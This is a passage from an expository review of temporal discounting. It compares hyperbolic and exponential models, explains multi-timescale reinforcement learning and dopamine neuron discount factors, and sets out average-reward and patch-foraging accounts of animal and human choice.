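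### Could the curve be adaptive?

A delayed reward may never arrive. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* gives the examples of a rival raiding an animal's food store and a debtor defaulting on a loan. If the risk per unit of time, called the hazard rate, is known and constant at λ, a reward due at time t has a chance e^(−λt) of surviving until then. This leads to exponential discounting, as with an episode that may end at any step.

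Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, asked what follows if the animal doesn't know λ. It then has to average the survival chance over all the values that λ might have. Suppose its beliefs about λ follow an exponential distribution with mean k, so that low risks are more likely than high ones: f(λ) = (1/k)e^(−λ/k). The average is

∫₀^∞ (1/k)e^(−λ/k) × e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) ∫₀^∞ e^(−λ(t + 1/k)) dλ = (1/k) × 1/(t + 1/k) = 1/(1 + kt)

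This is exactly the hyperbolic curve. A reward that survives for a long time was probably never at much risk, so distant rewards depend mostly on the worlds in which λ is low. After a time t without a loss, the expected hazard rate has fallen from k to k/(1 + kt). (The same averaging explains why a brain's blend of many exponential values can look hyperbolic.)

Dasgupta and Maskin point out that Sozou's model explains why an animal would be more patient about a distant pair of rewards than about a near pair, but not why it would change its mind about one pair as time passes. As the wait goes on and nothing bad happens, the animal's estimate of the risk should fall, which gives it no reason to become impatient.

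In the earlier example, with k = 0.1 per day, Sozou's agent, which discounts only for risk, prefers $100 in 45 days to $50 in 30. After 30 safe days, its expected hazard rate is 2.5% a day, so the $100, now 15 days off, is worth 100/(1 + 0.025 × 15), or about $73. The agent still prefers it to the $50. If one mishap would destroy both rewards, the ratio between their values is the same as at the start. The agent's preference would reverse only if it forgot the 30 safe days and returned to its original beliefs.

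Dasgupta and Maskin therefore propose a different kind of uncertainty, about when a reward will arrive. In their example, a blackbird can watch either a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush. The blackberries contain more calories but will probably ripen later, though either crop might ripen early. Crows may eat the fruit while the bird waits. As days pass without fruit ripening, the bird loses some of its chance of an early meal from each bush. The loss in expected calories is larger for the blackberries, because that meal is larger.

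Suppose the raspberries are worth 100 and are most likely to ripen on day 5, while the blackberries are worth 125 and are most likely to ripen on day 10. Judged from day 0, each crop has an 8% chance of ripening on each day before its most likely one, and crows arrive at a rate of 10% a day. Dasgupta and Maskin's formula values the raspberries at 67.9 and the blackberries at 72.4 on day 0, so the bird watches the blackberries. If nothing has ripened by day 4, the values are 91.0 for the raspberries and 86.5 for the blackberries, so the bird should move to the raspberries.

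This bird gains by changing its mind, so it has no reason to commit in advance. In a laboratory box, though, food never comes early. Dasgupta and Maskin suppose that evolution gave pigeons an urge to switch that suits the uncertainty they typically face, and that this urge misleads them in the box until they learn otherwise. This fits the commitment experiments, where few birds used the commitment key in early rounds and most of those that later did had often switched to the smaller reward.

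The model was built to explain reversals that researchers had already seen, so its fit to them isn't an independent test of the model. It also depends on assumptions about nature that nobody has checked for pigeons. For instance, if only the nearer reward could arrive early, it would become less attractive relative to the later one as the animal waited. Dasgupta and Maskin call for studies of the choices that different species typically face.

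Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson, in *Myopia and Discounting* (2017), derive the hyperbola from poor foresight instead. Their agent doesn't care when a reward comes, but it can only estimate how good the reward will be, and its estimates get noisier with distance. A sensible agent trusts a noisy estimate less and moves it towards what it would expect on average. If the average is zero, the true values have variance σ_u², and the noise has variance σ²t, the agent should multiply its estimate by

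σ_u²/(σ_u² + σ²t) = 1/(1 + kt), where k = σ²/σ_u²

The agent therefore behaves like a hyperbolic discounter although it is perfectly patient. Better forecasting lowers k, so people should discount less in areas they know well or when they have time to think. Gabaix and Laibson's agents reverse their preferences but don't want to commit themselves, because they don't see a self-control problem. Their model therefore doesn't explain well why people open Christmas accounts or why the pigeons learned to remove their own temptation, though it could still explain part of the discount curve.

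### What the formula leaves out

In people, k depends on the size of the reward as well as on the chooser. According to *How Costs Influence Decision Values for Mixed Outcomes*, Thaler's participants discounted $60 by 39% over a year, $350 by 34% and $4,000 by 29%. Psychologists call this the magnitude effect. *Discounting of delayed food rewards in pigeons and rats* (2004) reports that a simple hyperbola fitted both species, but that neither reliably showed the effect. The similar curves in animals and people may therefore come from different mechanisms.

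The hazard account has trouble explaining the magnitude effect. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* divides that account into two assumptions: the perceived chance of getting a reward falls hyperbolically with delay, and people value the reward at its size multiplied by that chance. For these assumptions to produce the magnitude effect, people would have to think an experimenter more likely to pay a promised $4,000 than a promised $60. A fixed penalty for waiting would explain the effect more easily, since the penalty matters less when the reward is large, but then animals should show the effect too. Noisy foresight could explain it if people think harder about large sums.

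Takahashi reports that people discount food and addictive drugs faster than money. Money is an odd reward to use in these experiments because people needn't enjoy it on the day they receive it. Someone who is impatient for a meal out but can borrow cheaply should still wait for $100 next week and borrow against it today. If people did this, their choices about money would reveal the interest rate they can get, however impatient they were. A rate of 277% a year suggests that Thaler's participants didn't. Still, money tasks are at best an indirect measure of how quickly people discount enjoyment.

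Another finding contradicts every discount curve that depends only on delay. The psychologist Daniel Read found that people discount more over a given period when it is divided into shorter intervals. Suppose someone cuts a reward's value by 20% for each of three successive eight-month intervals, which leaves 0.8³, or 51%, of the value. When asked about the whole two years at once, the same person might keep 60%. With a hyperbola, the fractions kept over the three intervals would multiply to the fraction kept over the two years. Read's effect, called subadditive discounting, offers another explanation for Thaler's results. All of Thaler's delays began immediately, so the longer delays were also longer intervals. The discount rates could have fallen because people discount long intervals less per month, even if they aren't especially impatient about the present.

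Time perception might explain some of these patterns. Takahashi suggests that people perceive time roughly logarithmically, so that each extra month feels shorter than the last. If a delay D feels like a × ln(1 + bD), and a person discounts that felt delay exponentially at a rate r, the value left is

e^(−ra ln(1 + bD)) = 1/(1 + bD)^(ra)

This is the hyperboloid again, which reduces to the simple hyperbola when ra = 1. Hazard, noisy foresight and distorted time can all produce much the same curve, so a good fit is weak evidence for any one of them.

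The most direct challenge to hyperbolic discounting comes from testing the same people again later. The hyperbola implies that people will change their minds as a date approaches, but many human studies ask about a near pair of rewards and a distant pair on the same day, and count a different answer as a reversal. When Yoram Halevy retested participants for *Time Consistency* (2015), at least half chose consistently over time, so reversals were less common than they would be if everyone discounted hyperbolically. About half of those who did change their minds had treated near and distant pairs alike on a single day, so neither a hyperbola nor the present-bias factor β would have predicted their change.

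Discounting can be steep without being inconsistent. *Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?* notes that people's hyperbolic discount rates correlate with many unhealthy behaviours, but a consistent exponential discounter with a high rate would also smoke or overeat. Planning to stop and then failing to is better evidence for a discount curve that allows preference reversals.

### Seconds and years

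In the laboratory, pigeons and rats discount over seconds. Mazur and Biondi's results suggest that food loses value four or five times more slowly for rats than for pigeons. In *Impulsive Choices Emerge When the Anterior Cingulate Cortex Fails to Encode Deliberative*, rats were equally likely to choose an immediate reward or one delayed by 8 seconds. The fitted k had a magnitude of 0.081. Taken as a rate per second, this means that a reward loses half its value in about 12 seconds. In *Aging impairs deliberation and behavioral flexibility in inter-temporal choice*, rats could adjust the delay before a three-pellet reward, and they settled at around 10.5 seconds.

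Thaler's participants discounted $30 by half when it was delayed by three months. That delay is more than 600,000 times as long as the 12 seconds for rats, but the tasks are so different that we can learn little about the species from the ratio. The rats worked for food and sat through the delay on every trial, whereas the people imagined sums of money and could have done other things while they waited.

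*Humans Can Adopt Optimal Discounting Strategy under Real-Time Constraints* tested people under conditions closer to those of the animal experiments. They chose repeatedly between 5 yen after a short delay and 20 yen after a longer one, and had to wait through each delay with a limited total time to earn. Most people discounted exponentially, at a rate close to the one that would earn the most money. Both the steepness and the shape of the discount curve can therefore change with the task, so a person's k for money over months can't be treated as a fixed property of the brain.

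## Many exponential timescales learned in parallel

A brain that runs many TD learners in parallel could choose hyperbolically even though each learner discounts exponentially. Kurth-Nelson and Redish proposed such a model in 2009. As Fedus and colleagues describe it, the model consists of many small learners called µAgents, each of which learns with a single discount factor and votes on what to do next. On Mazur's adjusting-delay procedure, the combined votes came close to hyperbolic discounting.

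### How exponentials add up to a hyperbola

Two learners are enough to make preferences reverse. Suppose one has a γ of 0.5 per day and the other 0.95, and a person acts on the average of their values. The person can have $50 now or $100 in five days. The impatient learner values the $100 at about $3 and the patient one at about $77. The average is about $40, so the person takes the $50.

If both payments are delayed by another ten days, the impatient learner values both at almost nothing. The average values are then about $15 for the $50 and $23 for the $100, so the person prefers to wait. Neither learner has changed its ranking, but the impatient learner, which strongly affects choices between near rewards, has almost no effect on choices between distant ones.

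With enough learners, the blend becomes exactly hyperbolic. If their discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weight on a reward t steps away is

∫₀¹ γ^t dγ = 1/(1 + t)

Sozou averaged over unknown risks in the same way. But a brain has a limited number of learners, so the table compares the hyperbola with the average of ten learners whose discount factors run from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.1.

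| Delay in steps | Hyperbola | Average of ten exponentials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 0.167 | 0.165 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.087 |
| 30 | 0.032 | 0.022 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.0006 |

The blend matches the hyperbola closely for about ten steps. The most patient learner has an effective horizon of 20 steps. Well beyond that, the blend falls exponentially because only this learner still gives the reward any noticeable value. A limited set of learners can therefore approximate a hyperbola only up to roughly the horizon of its most patient member.

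Fedus and colleagues built the idea into a deep-learning agent. One neural network learns a separate set of values for each of many discount factors, using ordinary TD methods. A weighted sum of these values approximates the hyperbolic value, and other weights give other discount curves. They tested the method in Pathworld, a small environment where the agent chooses between paths. Longer paths give larger rewards but are riskier, and the risk of each step is hidden from the agent. The weighted sum approximated hyperbolic discounting well in this environment.

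They then moved to Atari games, where learning values over many horizons unexpectedly often improved on Rainbow, a strong agent at the time. This benefit didn't depend on hyperbolic discounting. The extra values served as an auxiliary task, which a network learns because doing so improves its internal representation of the game. The Atari result is therefore evidence that learning several horizons helps training, but it doesn't show that an agent scores higher by acting on a hyperbolic blend of them.

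### Separating a reward's size from its delay

A single value combines how big a reward is with how long it will take to arrive. Suppose a high tone tells a mouse that one drop of water will come after one second, and a low tone that eight drops will come after four seconds. A learner with γ = 0.5 per second values the high tone at 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 and the low tone at 8 × 0.5⁴ = 0.5, so it can't tell them apart. A learner with γ = 0.25 values them at 0.25 and 0.031.

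With both learners, the mouse could work out the size and the delay. For one reward of size R after a delay t, dividing one value by the other cancels the size:

V₁/V₂ = Rγ₁^t / Rγ₂^t = (γ₁/γ₂)^t

Here γ₁/γ₂ is 2. The ratio of the values is 2 = 2¹ for the high tone and 16 = 2⁴ for the low tone, so the delays are one second and four seconds. Dividing 0.5 by 0.5¹ and by 0.5⁴ then gives the sizes, one drop and eight drops. The method works even before learning is complete. If both learners started at zero and have so far learned half of each value, the halves also cancel in the ratio.

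However, two values can't describe more than one reward. If a tone predicts both the single drop after one second and the eight drops after four, its values are 1 and 0.281. The same calculation then gives about 3.6 drops after 1.8 seconds, a reward that never comes. Describing more rewards takes more discount factors.

For any pattern of rewards, the value with discount factor γ is V(γ) = Σ γ^t E[r_t]. This function of γ is the z-transform of the expected rewards, the discrete version of the Laplace transform. The transform is reversible, so the values from an unlimited set of learners, each with a different γ, would determine the expected reward at every future moment. With a limited set, the reconstruction is approximate and sensitive to noise, especially for late rewards. In the example, adding an error of 0.01 to the values from the γ = 0.25 learner changes the decoded delay from 1 second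 to 0.94 for the high tone, and from 4 seconds to 3.6 for the low tone.

Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, tested how much an agent gains from this information. Their simulated agent moved along a track of 15 positions with a reward somewhere on it, and learned the value of the starting position with three discount factors, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.99. A small neural network then used the three values to answer questions. For comparison, other agents had three copies of the same discount factor. The agents with different discount factors were better at reporting when the reward would come regardless of its size, even before they had finished learning. Only agents with several discount factors could reliably report the reward's hyperbolic value.

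Agents that learned several timescales in parallel also did better when experience was scarce. In a branching maze, most positions gave small random rewards, but two always gave a reward of 1. One was close to the fork where the agent had to choose, and the other was far from its fork. After only three runs through the maze, agents with γ = 0.6 chose correctly 77% of the time, those with γ = 0.99 did so 83% of the time, and those with both did so 94% of the time. Agents with a low γ do well near the certain reward because they give little weight to the random rewards beyond it, but only agents with a high γ can detect the certain reward from far away. This refines the earlier finding that a short horizon protects against noise, because the best horizon can also vary within one task.

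### Discount factors of single dopamine neurons

Masset and colleagues then looked for a range of discount factors in mice. They analysed recordings from an earlier study in which researchers had made dopamine neurons sensitive to light, so any neuron that fired promptly after a flash from an implanted optical fibre was very likely a dopamine neuron.

In the cued-delay task, eight mice smelled one of four odours on each trial, which signalled that water would arrive after 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds. A green screen came on 1.25 seconds before the odour, so that the neurons' response to the odour would mostly reflect its value rather than surprise at the start of a trial. The mice started licking later when the wait was longer, which shows that they had learned the delays.

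The researchers recorded 78 dopamine neurons and analysed 50. They left out neurons that fired too little or whose responses the discount curve couldn't predict, so the results describe only neurons that discount in an orderly way. For each neuron, they fitted the firing rate just after the odour with

firing rate = b + aγ^D

where D is the delay in seconds, b is a baseline and a is the strength of the response. Some neurons responded strongly only to the odour for the shortest delay, while others responded to all four odours, with a gradual decline. The mean discount factor was 0.56 per second, with a standard deviation of 0.21. The time constant is −1/ln γ, which gives 1.7 seconds for the mean, and about 1.0 and 3.8 seconds for neurons one standard deviation below and above it.

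Exponential curves fitted single neurons better than hyperbolas did, as the theory of parallel learners predicts. The neurons also carried information about timing. The researchers estimated each neuron's γ from half of the trials, then used a noise-resistant version of the inverse transform to decode the delay from the other half, and the decoded times were close to the true ones. Decoding got much worse when they shuffled the neurons so that the decoder used the wrong γ for each. A model in which all neurons shared one discount factor did worse for the three longer delays, but not for the 0.6-second one.

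This shows that the neurons carry the information, but not that the brain uses it. The researchers gave the decoder every neuron's discount factor and combined neurons from different mice. Two mice had enough recorded neurons to decode separately, and the method worked in both.

In the second experiment, thirteen mice watched a virtual corridor move past them at constant speed and got water after 7.35 seconds, whatever they did. On average, dopamine neurons fired more and more as the reward approached, a pattern called a dopamine ramp. But of the 90 neurons, 53 ramped up, 32 ramped down and 5 showed no clear slope.

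Different discount factors can explain these opposite slopes. Suppose value rises by 25% every second as the reward gets closer. The TD error is the new value multiplied by γ, minus the old value. For a neuron with γ = 0.8, it is 0.8 × 1.25 − 1 = 0, so the neuron's firing stays flat. With γ = 0.9, the error is 12.5% of the current value, so it grows as value grows. With γ = 0.5, it is −37.5% of the current value, so firing keeps falling. If the rate of increase changes along the track, the firing of a neuron with an intermediate γ can fall and then rise, as it did in some of the recorded neurons.

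The researchers fitted one shared value curve and a separate γ for each neuron, and found a mean γ of 0.42 per second, or a time constant of 1.2 seconds. A version in which each neuron learned its own values gave similar results. Of the 90 neurons, 53 came from two mice, although the model also fitted the data from each of those mice separately.

The researchers recorded 43 of the neurons in both tasks on the same day. The neurons' discount factors in the two tasks had a rank correlation of 0.45, so neurons that discounted steeply in one task tended to do so in the other. When the researchers repeatedly re-estimated both sets from random halves of the trials, the average correlation was 0.34. Measurement noise must have weakened these moderate correlations, because mice did only about 80 trials per session in the cued-delay task, or roughly 20 per odour. The researchers could also use discount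 factors from the virtual track to decode the three longer delays in the odour task. Masset and colleagues conclude that a neuron's discount factor, or at least its rank among other neurons, is a property of the cell.

### Size and timing in one code

A team in Lisbon also found a range of discount factors, along with a second kind of variety, and published the results in *Nature* as *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons* (2025). Sousa's doctoral thesis, *Signatures and Consequences of Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2024), describes the same experiment in more detail.

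The additional variety comes from distributional reinforcement learning, in which learners differ in how strongly they react to good surprises relative to bad ones. Suppose a reward is 1 or 9 microlitres of water with equal chance. A learner that reacts equally to both settles on a prediction of 5. One that reacts three times as strongly to good surprises settles on 7, because 3 × (9 − 7) = 7 − 1, and one with the opposite bias settles on 3. Together, their predictions describe the spread of possible rewards as well as the average. If the learners also differ in γ, they can together describe how large a reward might be and when it might come.

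Sousa's team analysed 43 dopamine neurons from six mice. Four odours predicted the same amount of water after 0, 1.5, 3 or 6 seconds. A fifth predicted a variable amount, with the same average, after 3 seconds. The neurons discounted at different rates, and the researchers could decode the delays from less than half a second of firing after the odour. After they corrected for each neuron's discounting, its response to the variable-reward odour also reflected how optimistic or pessimistic its response to the reward itself was. In a Champalimaud Foundation statement (2025), Joe Paton, who led the research, described the result as "a coordinate system of when it might arrive and how big it might be".

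The sample was uneven, with 29 of the 43 neurons coming from two mice. Five neurons had estimated discount factors reliably above 1, which would mean a reward gains value with delay. The researchers hadn't recorded three of those five with the 0-second delay. When they substituted an estimate for the missing response, the discount factors were no longer clearly above 1.

The neurons' discount factors also seemed to adapt. With a limited number of neurons, the brain can represent timing more precisely if their timescales match the delays that actually occur. Near the end of each session, the researchers removed either the longest or the shortest delay. Discount factors fell when the longest delay was removed, as the theory predicts (one-tailed p = 0.04), but didn't clearly rise when the shortest was removed (p = 0.3). The evidence for adaptation is weak, since the first result only just reached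 significance. Adaptation needn't conflict with Masset and colleagues' finding that discount factors are a property of individual cells, because they could fall across the whole population while each neuron kept its rank.

An animal with a map of reward sizes and times could also change its horizon without new learning. Sousa simulated mice that foraged at patches offering different amounts of food at different times. As dawn approached, the mice had less time left and needed to favour quick rewards. A mouse with a map could apply a steeper discount to what it already knew and switch at once, whereas a standard TD learner had to relearn its values from experience. How far ahead such an animal looks would depend on how the rest of its brain weighted the map, not on any single neuron's γ.

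### A circuit that could set the discount factor

If each dopamine neuron has its own discount factor, γ, some physical mechanism must set it. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, a 2025 preprint, proposes that a circuit can compute the TD error by adding its latest input and subtracting its earlier input. The value of γ then depends on how strong the addition is relative to the subtraction.

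To test this, the researchers studied neurons in the nucleus accumbens, part of a deep brain region called the striatum. These neurons carry a value-like signal and connect to dopamine neurons, partly through other cells. In untrained mice, the researchers used light to make the accumbens neurons fire in seven patterns, including steady bursts and rising and falling ramps, and measured the resulting dopamine release.

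A steady burst of stimulation is the most informative test of γ. If value stays at 10 and γ is 1, the error is zero. If γ is 0.9, the error is −1, and doubling the value to 20 doubles the error to −2. Dopamine release was consistent with a γ below 1. It jumped at the start of a burst, settled below its normal level while the burst continued, and settled lower when the stimulation was stronger. A model with one TD step predicted the responses well, and adding more steps didn't improve its predictions.

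The response to a brief input has a fast positive part and a slower negative part. γ is 1 when the two parts are the same size and falls as the negative part grows relative to the positive part. The researchers estimated a γ of 0.53 per second from the firing of single dopamine neurons, close to Masset and colleagues' 0.56, although the mice in this study weren't waiting for any reward.

The circuit also matters when animals learn about real rewards. When the researchers silenced the same part of the accumbens in mice that had learned to expect water after an odour, dopamine neurons responded much more to the expected water, as if it were unexpected. Their response to unexpected water didn't change. But nobody has yet altered the balance of this circuit and shown that an animal becomes more or less patient. The preprint presents this effect on patience as a hypothesis for future experiments.

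### From neurons to choices

The evidence connecting these discount factors to behaviour is weak. Masset and colleagues measured how quickly anticipatory licking declined with delay, and found no correlation with the discount factors of the neurons they recorded at the same time. Licking on the virtual track didn't correlate with them either. These results don't rule out a connection, because the mice never chose between a small reward soon and a larger one later, and licking may be a poor measure of how much they valued the water. Sousa and colleagues did find a link between licking and the delay decoded from dopamine neurons, which was shorter on trials when mice started licking early. These neurons could therefore reflect when a mouse expects water even if their discount factors don't determine its patience.

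An older study provides stronger evidence of a link with choice, but it contradicts the claim that single neurons discount exponentially. In 2008, Kobayashi and Schultz recorded dopamine neurons in monkeys and found that responses to cues fell hyperbolically with delay. *How Costs Influence Decision Values for Mixed Outcomes* reports that the responses fell at a rate similar to the discount rate in the same monkeys' choices.

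Masset and colleagues suspect that the hyperbolic shape came from the measurement at zero delay, for which the earlier study used responses to uncued rewards. Unpredicted rewards cause unusually large responses, partly because they are startling. If the first point on an exponential curve is too high, the curve appears to drop steeply and then level off, like a hyperbola. This explanation is reasonable, but Masset and colleagues didn't test it on monkeys, and it doesn't explain why the neurons' discounting matched the monkeys' choices. Discount factors also vary between neurons in monkeys. *Topographic distinction in long-term value signals* describes one dopamine neuron that responded as if γ were 0.66, and another, in a different part of the midbrain, whose responses reflected only immediate rewards.

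The estimates in mice also vary a lot. The table shows what each discount factor implies for the value of a reward ten seconds away. The estimate of about 0.9 for Sousa's neurons comes from the hardwired-circuit preprint.

| Source of the estimate | γ per second | Time constant | Value left after 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masset and colleagues, virtual track | 0.42 | 1.2 seconds | 0.02% |
| *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* | 0.53 | 1.6 seconds | 0.2% |
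| Masset and colleagues, cued delays | 0.56 | 1.7 seconds | 0.3% |
| Sousa, cued delays | about 0.9 | about 9.5 seconds | about 35% |

The fitting method may account for part of the gap. Masset and colleagues' formula includes a baseline that doesn't shrink with delay, whereas Sousa's uses only a discount factor and a response strength for each neuron. If a neuron's response is 2 + 8 × 0.56^D, where D is the delay in seconds, it falls from 10 at no delay to about 2.2 at six seconds. An exponential without a baseline that passes through those two points has a γ of 0.78 instead of 0.56. The range of delays doesn't obviously explain the gap, since Sousa used shorter delays but found neurons that appeared to discount less steeply.

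On any of these estimates, the neurons have time horizons of only seconds. Even with a γ of 0.9 per second, a reward one minute away would keep less than 0.2% of its value. Combining the signals of such neurons could explain why a rat or pigeon discounts hyperbolically over several seconds. It couldn't explain why Thaler's participants still gave considerable weight to money three years away, because the combined horizon can't be much longer than the longest individual one. Either people have neurons with far longer horizons that nobody has recorded, or their choices about distant rewards depend on something other than a fixed discount per second. Experiments with delays of less than ten seconds can't distinguish between these explanations.

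### Artificial agents that choose their own blend

Masset also co-wrote *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, which tries to have the agent learn how to combine timescales. The agent learns ten sets of values, with discount factors from 0.5 to 1. A small network weights each set according to the agent's current position, and the agent acts on the weighted average. The weights are trained with γ = 1 to maximize total undiscounted reward, so the values with lower discount factors are useful only if they help achieve that.

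The researchers gave the agent three grid-world tasks in a row, for 4,000 episodes each. It had to collect scattered rewards, then reach a goal while avoiding lava, then reach a jackpot before it disappeared and pick up smaller rewards afterwards. Its total reward per episode stayed between 36 and 40 points across all ten runs, comparable to that of an agent using the best single discount factor for each task. It learned to reach the jackpot in every run, including some in which an agent with only the favoured discount factor failed.

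The agent was less reliable at finding the right horizon, and the outcome depended on the random seed, which differed in each run. On the goal-reaching task, the network favoured discount factors outside the best range in two runs. On the jackpot task, four runs settled on a good discount factor and five gave more weight to poor ones (the paper gives the outcome of only nine of the ten runs). This may be why the agent missed some of the smaller rewards in those five runs.

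The experiment also doesn't show whether the method works with large neural networks, because the agent stored its values in a table with an entry for each position, direction and action. The agent had some help adapting its horizon, since the researchers reset its exploration and learning rate whenever the task changed and chose a different learning rate for each task. An animal usually has to notice for itself that circumstances have changed.

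## Maximising reward per unit of time instead of discounting

A bird that watches one bush for an hour gives up whatever it could have eaten elsewhere in that hour. Economists call this the opportunity cost of time, and it applies even if the bird doesn't mind when its food arrives. On this view, an animal turns down a delayed reward because it could get more in the meantime, not because the delay makes the reward itself less valuable. The animal can make this choice without a discount factor if it can estimate how much reward it usually gets per unit of time.

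### The average-reward objective

An average-reward agent tries to maximise ρ (rho), its long-run reward per step. Lloyd and Dayan (2015), in *Tamping Ramping*, define it as

ρ = lim_{n→∞} (1/n) E[r_0 + r_1 + … + r_{n−1}]

Without a discount, the total reward from any state could grow for ever. The agent therefore measures the value of a state relative to the average, as V(s) = E[Σ (r_t − ρ)]. The TD error becomes

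δ = r − ρ + V(s′) − V(s)

The average-reward TD error uses the next state's full value, rather than multiplying it by γ as the ordinary TD error does, and subtracts ρ at every step.

Suppose an agent walks round a loop of three positions, A, B and C, and gets 3 units each time it steps from C back to A. It earns 1 unit per step on average, so ρ = 1. If we set A's value to 0, B is worth 1 and C is worth 2, and every error is zero. On the step from A to B, for example, δ = 0 − 1 + 1 − 0 = 0. Only the differences between the values matter, so we could add 100 to all three. If the agent stays at B for a step, δ = 0 − 1 + 1 − 1 = −1, which is the unit it could have earned by moving on.

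### When rate maximising looks like impatience

Ecologists came to this idea separately. Namboodiri, Mihalas and Shuler (2014), in *Rationalizing Decision-Making*, trace it to a 1966 paper by MacArthur and Pianka, who argued that animals should forage so as to take in the most energy per unit of time. Suppose an animal repeatedly chooses between rewards, and that each reward of size r comes after a delay t and is followed by a fixed wait I. If it always takes the same option, its rate of reward is

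r/(I + t) = (1/I) × r/(1 + t/I)

The factor 1/I is the same for every option, so the animal ranks them in the same order as a hyperbolic discounter with k = 1/I would. The hyperbola here comes from the timing of the task, not from a preference for early rewards.

Suppose an animal can choose between 1 unit of reward after 2 seconds and 3 units after 8 seconds, each followed by a 10-second wait. The small reward yields 1/12, or 0.083 units per second, and the large one 3/18, or 0.167, so the animal should take the large one. If it ignores the later wait, the rates appear to be 1/2 = 0.5 and 3/8 = 0.375, and it takes the small one. The two rates are equal if the animal assumes a 1-second wait, so it prefers the small reward only if it underestimates the true wait by more than a factor of ten.

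Animals do not always maximise their overall rate of reward. Many experimenters lengthen the wait after the small reward so that every trial takes equally long, as Ainslie and Herrnstein did with their pigeons. The larger reward then always gives the higher rate, yet animals often choose the smaller one. Ecologists responded that animals might maximise r/t, the rate up to the moment of reward. They argued that wild animals rarely choose between options with different waits afterwards, so this simpler rule usually leads them to the better option. But r/t is infinite for any immediate reward, so an animal that used it would choose a tiny reward now over a huge one a second later. As Namboodiri and colleagues point out, every study of discounting finds a finite k.

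Animals could still be maximising their rate of reward if they count the wait after the reward but misjudge its length. *Postreward delays and systematic biases in measures of animal temporal discounting* (Blanchard, Pearson and Hayden, 2013) tested this in monkeys. In the standard version of the task, every trial lasted 6 seconds, including an average wait of 3 seconds after the reward. The monkeys' choices gave no sign that they had connected the length of this wait with the option they chose. In a second version, the wait was the same for both options, and the researchers varied it between 0 and 10 seconds. The monkeys responded to it as if it were much shorter than it was. When the researchers made the wait more noticeable, the monkeys chose the larger reward more often. *Explicit Information Reduces Discounting Behavior in Monkeys* (Pearson, Hayden and Platt, 2010) had already found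 that monkeys seem less impatient when cues show them all the delays.

This changes what a fitted k might mean. Blanchard and Hayden (2015), in *Monkeys Are More Patient in a Foraging Task*, estimated k for four monkeys at between 0.38 and 0.77 per second, which makes 1/k 1.3 to 2.6 seconds. If the monkeys are discounting, 1/k is the delay at which juice loses half its value. If they are maximising reward rate, it is the wait they allow for after the reward. The actual wait averaged roughly 4 seconds, including the gap between trials. The same choices could therefore come from extreme impatience or from a fairly ordinary underestimate of that wait.

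*Rational inattention and tonic dopamine* offers an explanation, based on the cost of attention, for why a monkey would misjudge one delay and not the other. An animal can affect what it gets only before the reward arrives, so it has more reason to time that interval precisely than the wait that follows. In a simulation, less precise timing after the reward was enough to produce the underestimate. The review *Time discounting and time preference in animals* goes further and argues that very little evidence from these tasks shows impulsiveness. That is a strong conclusion, given that so much of the evidence comes from a few well-trained monkeys.

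### When to leave a patch

Foraging tasks let researchers compare animals' behaviour with an exact optimum. According to Eric Charnov's 1976 marginal value theorem, an animal should leave a patch of dwindling food when its rate of intake there drops to the average rate for the whole environment, including the time spent travelling between patches.

Suppose a bush yields 10 berries in the first minute, then 8, 6, 4 and 2, and the walk to the next bush takes 2 minutes. A bird that stays for two, three or four minutes at each bush averages 4.5, 4.8 or 4.67 berries a minute, so it should leave after three. The fourth minute would yield only 4 berries, less than the 4.8 it can average by moving on. If the walk takes 4 minutes, the best average falls to 3.5 and the fourth minute is worth staying for. The bird can decide when to leave by comparing the next minute's berries with the average rate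 ρ, without planning its route through all the bushes.

A forager that discounts future rewards should stay in a patch longer than the theorem predicts, because leaving delays the next meal. Blanchard and Hayden used this prediction to test whether the discount rates they had measured applied outside the original task. In their foraging task, a monkey that chose to stay in a patch got juice after 0.6 seconds. The amount started at 333 microlitres and fell by about 22 microlitres each time. If the monkey left, it waited 4.8, 8 or 12.8 seconds without juice and then started on a full patch. The same monkeys did both tasks in the same sessions.

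All four monkeys stayed longer when leaving took longer. They left much earlier than their fitted discount rates predicted, and Charnov's rule, which has no adjustable parameters, predicted their behaviour better in every case. On days when a monkey seemed more impatient in the choice task, it was no more reluctant to leave a patch. The comparison was fair to discounting because both tasks involved seconds of delay and drops of juice. But after the researchers removed outliers, which were probably accidental departures, three of the four stayed significantly longer than was optimal.

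Overstaying is common in many species, and misjudged waits don't fully explain it. In *Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks*, Kane and colleagues (2019) made eight rats wait either 3 or 12 seconds after each reward in a patch. A longer wait makes staying less profitable, and the rats correctly left earlier. If they had underestimated the wait, they would have overstayed by more when it was longer, but they overstayed by about the same amount in both conditions. The rats evidently noticed the delay after a reward, which Blanchard's monkeys mostly missed. Kane and colleagues also found that rats left a patch sooner when they had to wait for the food after choosing to stay, which looks much more like discounting than a timing mistake.

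People overstay too. In an experiment by Sara Constantino and Nathaniel Daw (2015), participants picked apples from virtual trees whose yield fell with each harvest. They changed how long they stayed at a tree when the environment became richer or poorer. A rule that compares the next harvest with a running average of past rewards predicted their choices better than ordinary TD learning. Kane and colleagues nevertheless count this among studies in which foragers stayed too long. People seem to make roughly the right comparison, but with a bias towards the current option.

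The theory also predicts that people should be less willing to wait when their time is worth more. Fung, Bode and Murawski (2017), in *High monetary reward rates and caloric rewards decrease temporal persistence*, gave participants tokens worth 1 cent that grew to 15 cents after a random delay. In one condition the delay was 0 to 12 seconds. In the other, most delays were short but a few lasted up to 90 seconds. People were about three times as likely to give up waiting in the second condition, where they earned 1.62 cents a second rather than 1.52. That difference seems far too small to triple the quitting rate, and the delays themselves explain the increase better. In the first condition a token is always due within 12 seconds, so the longer someone has waited, the less waiting remains. In the second, a token that hasn't matured after two seconds may well take a minute, and the most profitable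 policy was to give up after 2.13 seconds.

### Dopamine and the cost of being slow

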